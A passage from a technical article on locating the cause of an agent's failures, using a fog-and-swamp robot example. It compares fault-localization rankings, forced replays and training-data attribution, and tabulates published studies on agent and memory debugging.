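| Any one of the 40 training episodes | 9 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bridge | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0.11 |

If the engineer ranks only places, the swamp, where the failure shows, comes first. The robot made its mistake at the fork, but the fork ranks lower because every run passes it, including all 11 that succeed. Tarantula and D* also rank the swamp first.

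Morán and colleagues left ranking state-action pairs to future work. Doing so adds the turn toward the swamp to the list, but the turn ties with the swamp because the same ten runs contain both. The fog ties with them too if the engineer counts the weather as a component. More test runs of the same kind would not separate the three, since every foggy run would enter the swamp. Picking the earliest of the three doesn't help either, because it selects the fog, which was there before the robot reached the fork.

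### Changing the decision

The engineer can break the tie by putting the robot at the fork in fog and forcing it onto the bridge. Suppose nine of ten runs then pass, up from two. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. If the engineer instead changes the robot's action inside the swamp, only three of ten runs pass, an increase that could easily be luck.

No original test run had crossed the bridge in fog, so the engineer could not tell whether the swamp or poor visibility was causing the failures. The forced runs also show that the robot can cross the bridge safely in fog.

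Removing the fog in a simulator would also work, because the robot would then choose the bridge, but this doesn't make the fog a fault. An experiment cannot settle what the robot should be able to handle, so the engineer still has to decide that.

Pouget and colleagues' method, which randomly replaces decisions with a default action, would reveal the mistake only if that action, such as continuing straight ahead, led onto the bridge. McNamee and Chockler's causal effect instead compares the decision with a random one. The robot's turn succeeds 20% of the time, and a random choice between the two paths would succeed 55% of the time, so the effect is 0.2 − 0.55 = −0.35, which correctly marks the turn as worse than a random choice.

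### Mistakes the agent always makes

Some replay methods would miss the fork. Shah's Causal Agent Replay has the agent make the suspected decision again, but in fog this robot would choose the swamp every time.

The same problem affects a more thorough method by Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restore a failed run at different steps, let the agent continue many times from each, and measure how often it succeeds:

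```
V(t)           = chance that this agent succeeds if it continues after step t
drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)
decisive step  = the step with the largest drop
```

In a foggy run, the robot's chance of success is 20% both before and after the fork, because it was always going to take the path into the swamp. The chance drops later, when the robot gets stuck. The method compares each action with what the agent would usually do in that situation, so it cannot detect a mistake that the agent always makes.

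The first fatal step, as Ishmam and Marino define it, also comes after the fork. Two of the ten foggy runs got through the swamp, so entering it does not make success impossible.

Shen and colleagues' definition suits their purpose of deciding when an agent should abandon a run and start again. They tested it on a coding agent and 150 real software issues, selecting failed runs only from issues that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. The agent failed all eight attempts at 28 other issues, and by their definition those failures contain nothing to locate.

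For failures that vary from run to run, measuring the agent's chance of success provides a much stronger check on model judges than another person's opinion. Four judges gave 188 answers about 47 failed runs. Only seven answers named the decisive step, and 26 reported no mistake. The judges named a step in the remaining 162 answers, including those seven, but the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of those steps. A human annotator did not do much better, since the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten labeled steps tested.

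A judge who named the fork in the robot's run would be right about the fault and still score zero on this test, so these figures do not prove that the labels were wrong. But the labels were clearly poor for deciding when to restart. Restarting at the point indicated by the measurements raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a judge's label slightly lowered it.

### Tracing the decision to four episodes

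The engineer now knows which decision to correct, but not why the robot learned it. No ranking of the test runs can show the reason, because all 40 training episodes tie with the fork.

The engineer tests the cause directly by retraining the robot without the four false episodes. The retrained robot takes the bridge in fog and passes about nine runs in ten. As a control, the engineer retrains it with four other episodes removed instead, and the robot still turns into the swamp.

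It is hard to know which four episodes to remove, because there are 91,390 ways to choose four from 40. Removing only one episode at a time will not identify them if any two false rewards are enough to teach the robot the wrong turn, because at least three would always remain.

Training many robots on random subsets avoids this problem. Suppose each episode has a 50% chance of being included. A robot trained on a particular false episode learns the wrong turn if its subset also contains at least one of the other three, which happens 87.5% of the time. A robot trained without that episode learns the wrong turn only if its subset contains at least two of the other three, which happens 50% of the time. After correcting for the 40 episodes tested, the engineer would have to retrain about 100 robots for an 80% chance of detecting any given false episode.

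A gradient score needs only one training run, but it may rank the wrong episode first. Suppose 12 of the 40 training episodes took place in fog, and the robot starts with no preference between the two paths. A successful crossing earns 1 and a failure 0. The engineer scores each foggy episode by how much it changes the robot's preference for the swamp in the first update:

```
advantage = recorded return − average return of the 12 foggy episodes
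score     = ½ × advantage     if the robot entered the swamp
          = −½ × advantage    if the robot took the bridge
```

A positive score means the episode made the swamp more likely. The result depends on the size of the false reward, so the table shows the scores for recorded returns of 2 and 5 in the four false episodes.

| Foggy training episodes | Number | Correct return | Score, false return of 2 | Score, false return of 5 |
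|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the swamp, false reward | 4 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| Entered the swamp, correct reward | 2 | 0 | −0.54 | −1.04 |
| Crossed the bridge | 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Fell off the bridge | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

With a false return of 5, the four false episodes rank first. With a false return of 2, the fall from the bridge ranks above them, although its reward is correct. The false rewards have raised the average return, so even a successful crossing scores below it and slightly discourages the robot from using the bridge. If the engineer deleted only the top-ranked episode, the first update would still push the robot toward the swamp.

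A real network adds further complications, because an episode has many steps and the fork is only one of them. In BehaviorTrace, the gradients of whole responses mostly reflected things other than the planted word. Nautiyal also points out that a simpler method, searching for the word and combining the result with each response's advantage, would nearly reproduce the list of boosted responses. The engineer could similarly find the four episodes by listing all foggy episodes in which the robot entered the swamp and got an above-average return. This works only because the cause looks like the behavior. Such a search would have found nothing for sycophancy in OLMo 3, because the training data contained no visible examples of the behavior.

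### The published cases side by side

The table compares the main published cases. The third column shows what the researchers changed, either to find the cause or to test their method.

| Study | Component ranked | What varied | Source of the right answer | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues | Decision in a state | Random decisions | None; used the reward of pruned policies | 5,000 runs for CartPole | 90% of reward with 31% of states restored |
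| Morán and colleagues | Range of one state variable | Starting state | Planted reward of −25 | 100 episodes per agent | Planted range at or near the top |
| Kanwal and colleagues | Cube of space | Object and its position | None; predicted failures | 1,800 or 3,600 episodes per map | ROC-AUC of 0.704 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Sensor | Sensor readings | Planted sensor fault | An imitation model and reruns | 27 of 37 faults found |
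| Ge and colleagues (FAMAS) | Type of step | Only chance, over 20 reruns | Labels by three experts | 105 minutes per failure | Right step in 29.3% |
| Ishmam and Marino | Step | Nothing | Labels by two annotators | One model call per failure | Exact in 7%, early in 93% |
| Canale and Soulis | Step | The action at that step | Success after replay | Ten continuations per diagnosis | Best model repaired 51.3 points |
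| Shen and colleagues | Step | Point of restart | Measured chance of success | 331 continuations per failure | 7 of 188 judge answers right |
| Deng and colleagues (MemTrace) | Memory operation | Nothing | Labels by three people | Several model calls per failure | Right operation in 38.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues (MemDoctor) | Stage of the memory system | Stored and retrieved records | Planted errors | Up to five attempts | Right stage in 67% |
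| Hiraoka and colleagues (PIToD) | Group of 5,000 experiences | Half of the agent's networks | Planted false rewards | About a day for the humanoid | Strong effect in 7 of 8 tasks, but harmless by one measure |
| Liu and colleagues (RL-IF) | Training record | Records removed before retraining | Measured effect of removal | 32 retrainings per subset tested | Correlation of about 0.2 |
| Nautiyal, retraining | All boosted responses together | Responses removed before retraining | Planted bonus | One retraining per seed | Planted word in 3 to 7 fewer answers of 20 |
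| Nautiyal, gradients | Training step | Nothing | Planted bonus | One stored gradient per step | 38% to 42% right, like gradient size alone |

These results can't be used to rank the methods. MemDoctor reached its 67% by choosing among four stages with several attempts, while FAMAS had to find one step in a log where a random choice is right 14.4% of the time. The effort each method requires is also measured in different units, and a retraining that takes minutes for CartPole could take weeks for a large language model.

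Three studies in the table applied SBFL to a trained policy, but none of them both deliberately changed the agent's decisions and had a known fault to find. Pouget and colleagues replaced decisions at random but had no known fault. Morán and colleagues planted a fault but only observed the agent. Kanwal and colleagues did neither. It is therefore still unknown whether SBFL can find a bad decision planted in an agent, which is the most basic question about using it there.

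The studies that combined the two give the strongest evidence about causes, but some of them had an easier task than an engineer would. Nautiyal already knew which responses had earned the bonus and only had to confirm the cause by retraining. The MemDoctor study altered records to create failures, but its system diagnosed them by reading the records. Ziegler and colleagues came closest to the engineer's situation. They identified the faulty sensor from the robot's behavior and then tested the diagnosis by repairing the sensor, though they had only a short list of sensors to choose from.

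As of December 2026, no published study seems to compare SBFL with training-data attribution on the same failures. McNamee and Chockler come closest by comparing SBFL with their causal ranking, but both methods rank decisions during a run. Researchers who study failing agents mostly work separately from those who study training data. For example, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, covers the detection, localization and repair of failures in language-model agents. It defines an anomaly as something that goes wrong before, during or after the execution of a task. "Before" here means while setting up the agent's workflow for that task, so the definition would exclude a false reward recorded months earlier in training.

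### Ranking first, then intervening

Interventions are reliable but take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to choose what to test using a ranking, which is unreliable but takes little compute. The shortlist should contain more than one candidate because, in the Python bugs that Yang and colleagues tested, Ochiai put the faulty line in the top five about four times as often as in first place.

Suppose the walking robot's runs contain 30 different state-action pairs. Testing each with ten replays would take 300 runs. If the turn at the fork ties for first place with four actions inside the swamp, testing only those five would take 50 runs. The engineer should also repeat the original action from each of the same points, which doubles both totals.

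Shen and colleagues use a similar procedure, although their first stage is a rough measurement and not an SBFL ranking:

1. They restart the failed run from every fifth step, and from every tenth after step 50, with eight continuations each.
2. Where the success rate falls by at least 25 percentage points between two neighboring points, they test the step halfway between them. They repeat this until they have narrowed the drop down to one step.
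3. They increase the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.

They needed 331 continuations, whereas testing every step of an average 61-step run with 32 continuations would take nearly 2,000. Using fewer meant that both sides of the final decisive drop had the full 32 continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs. In the others, the confirmed drop shrank with more data, and a less well-tested drop became the largest. Restoring the runs was also a problem, because only 70 of the 94 they tried replayed exactly as recorded.

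The same approach works for training data. With a false return of 2, the gradient score ranked the fall from the bridge first and the four false episodes just behind it. An engineer who blamed only the top episode would be wrong. If the engineer removed the top five and retrained, the robot would take the bridge. Putting the fall back and retraining again would show that the fall was harmless.

Putting the false episodes back one at a time would also make each seem harmless, since the robot needs at least two of them to learn the wrong turn. The engineer would do better to watch the five recordings. In four of them, the robot sinks into the swamp and receives a reward. Correcting those rewards and retraining on all 40 episodes would then test the diagnosis without discarding any data.

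The forced runs need to come before the gradient scoring, because they show which decision was wrong and in what situation, and the engineer needs to know both to choose a good target for the gradient score. If the target were based on the swamp, where the first ranking pointed, the scores would pick out the episodes that taught the robot how to move through mud. Nautiyal's target failed in a similar way when it had the planted word in the wrong context.

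A full diagnosis would therefore rank the parts of the test runs and replay the top candidates to confirm which decision caused the failure. It would then rank the training episodes by how much they contributed to that decision and retrain without the top-ranked ones. Separate studies have tried each of these steps, but nobody seems to have published a test of the whole sequence on a planted fault.
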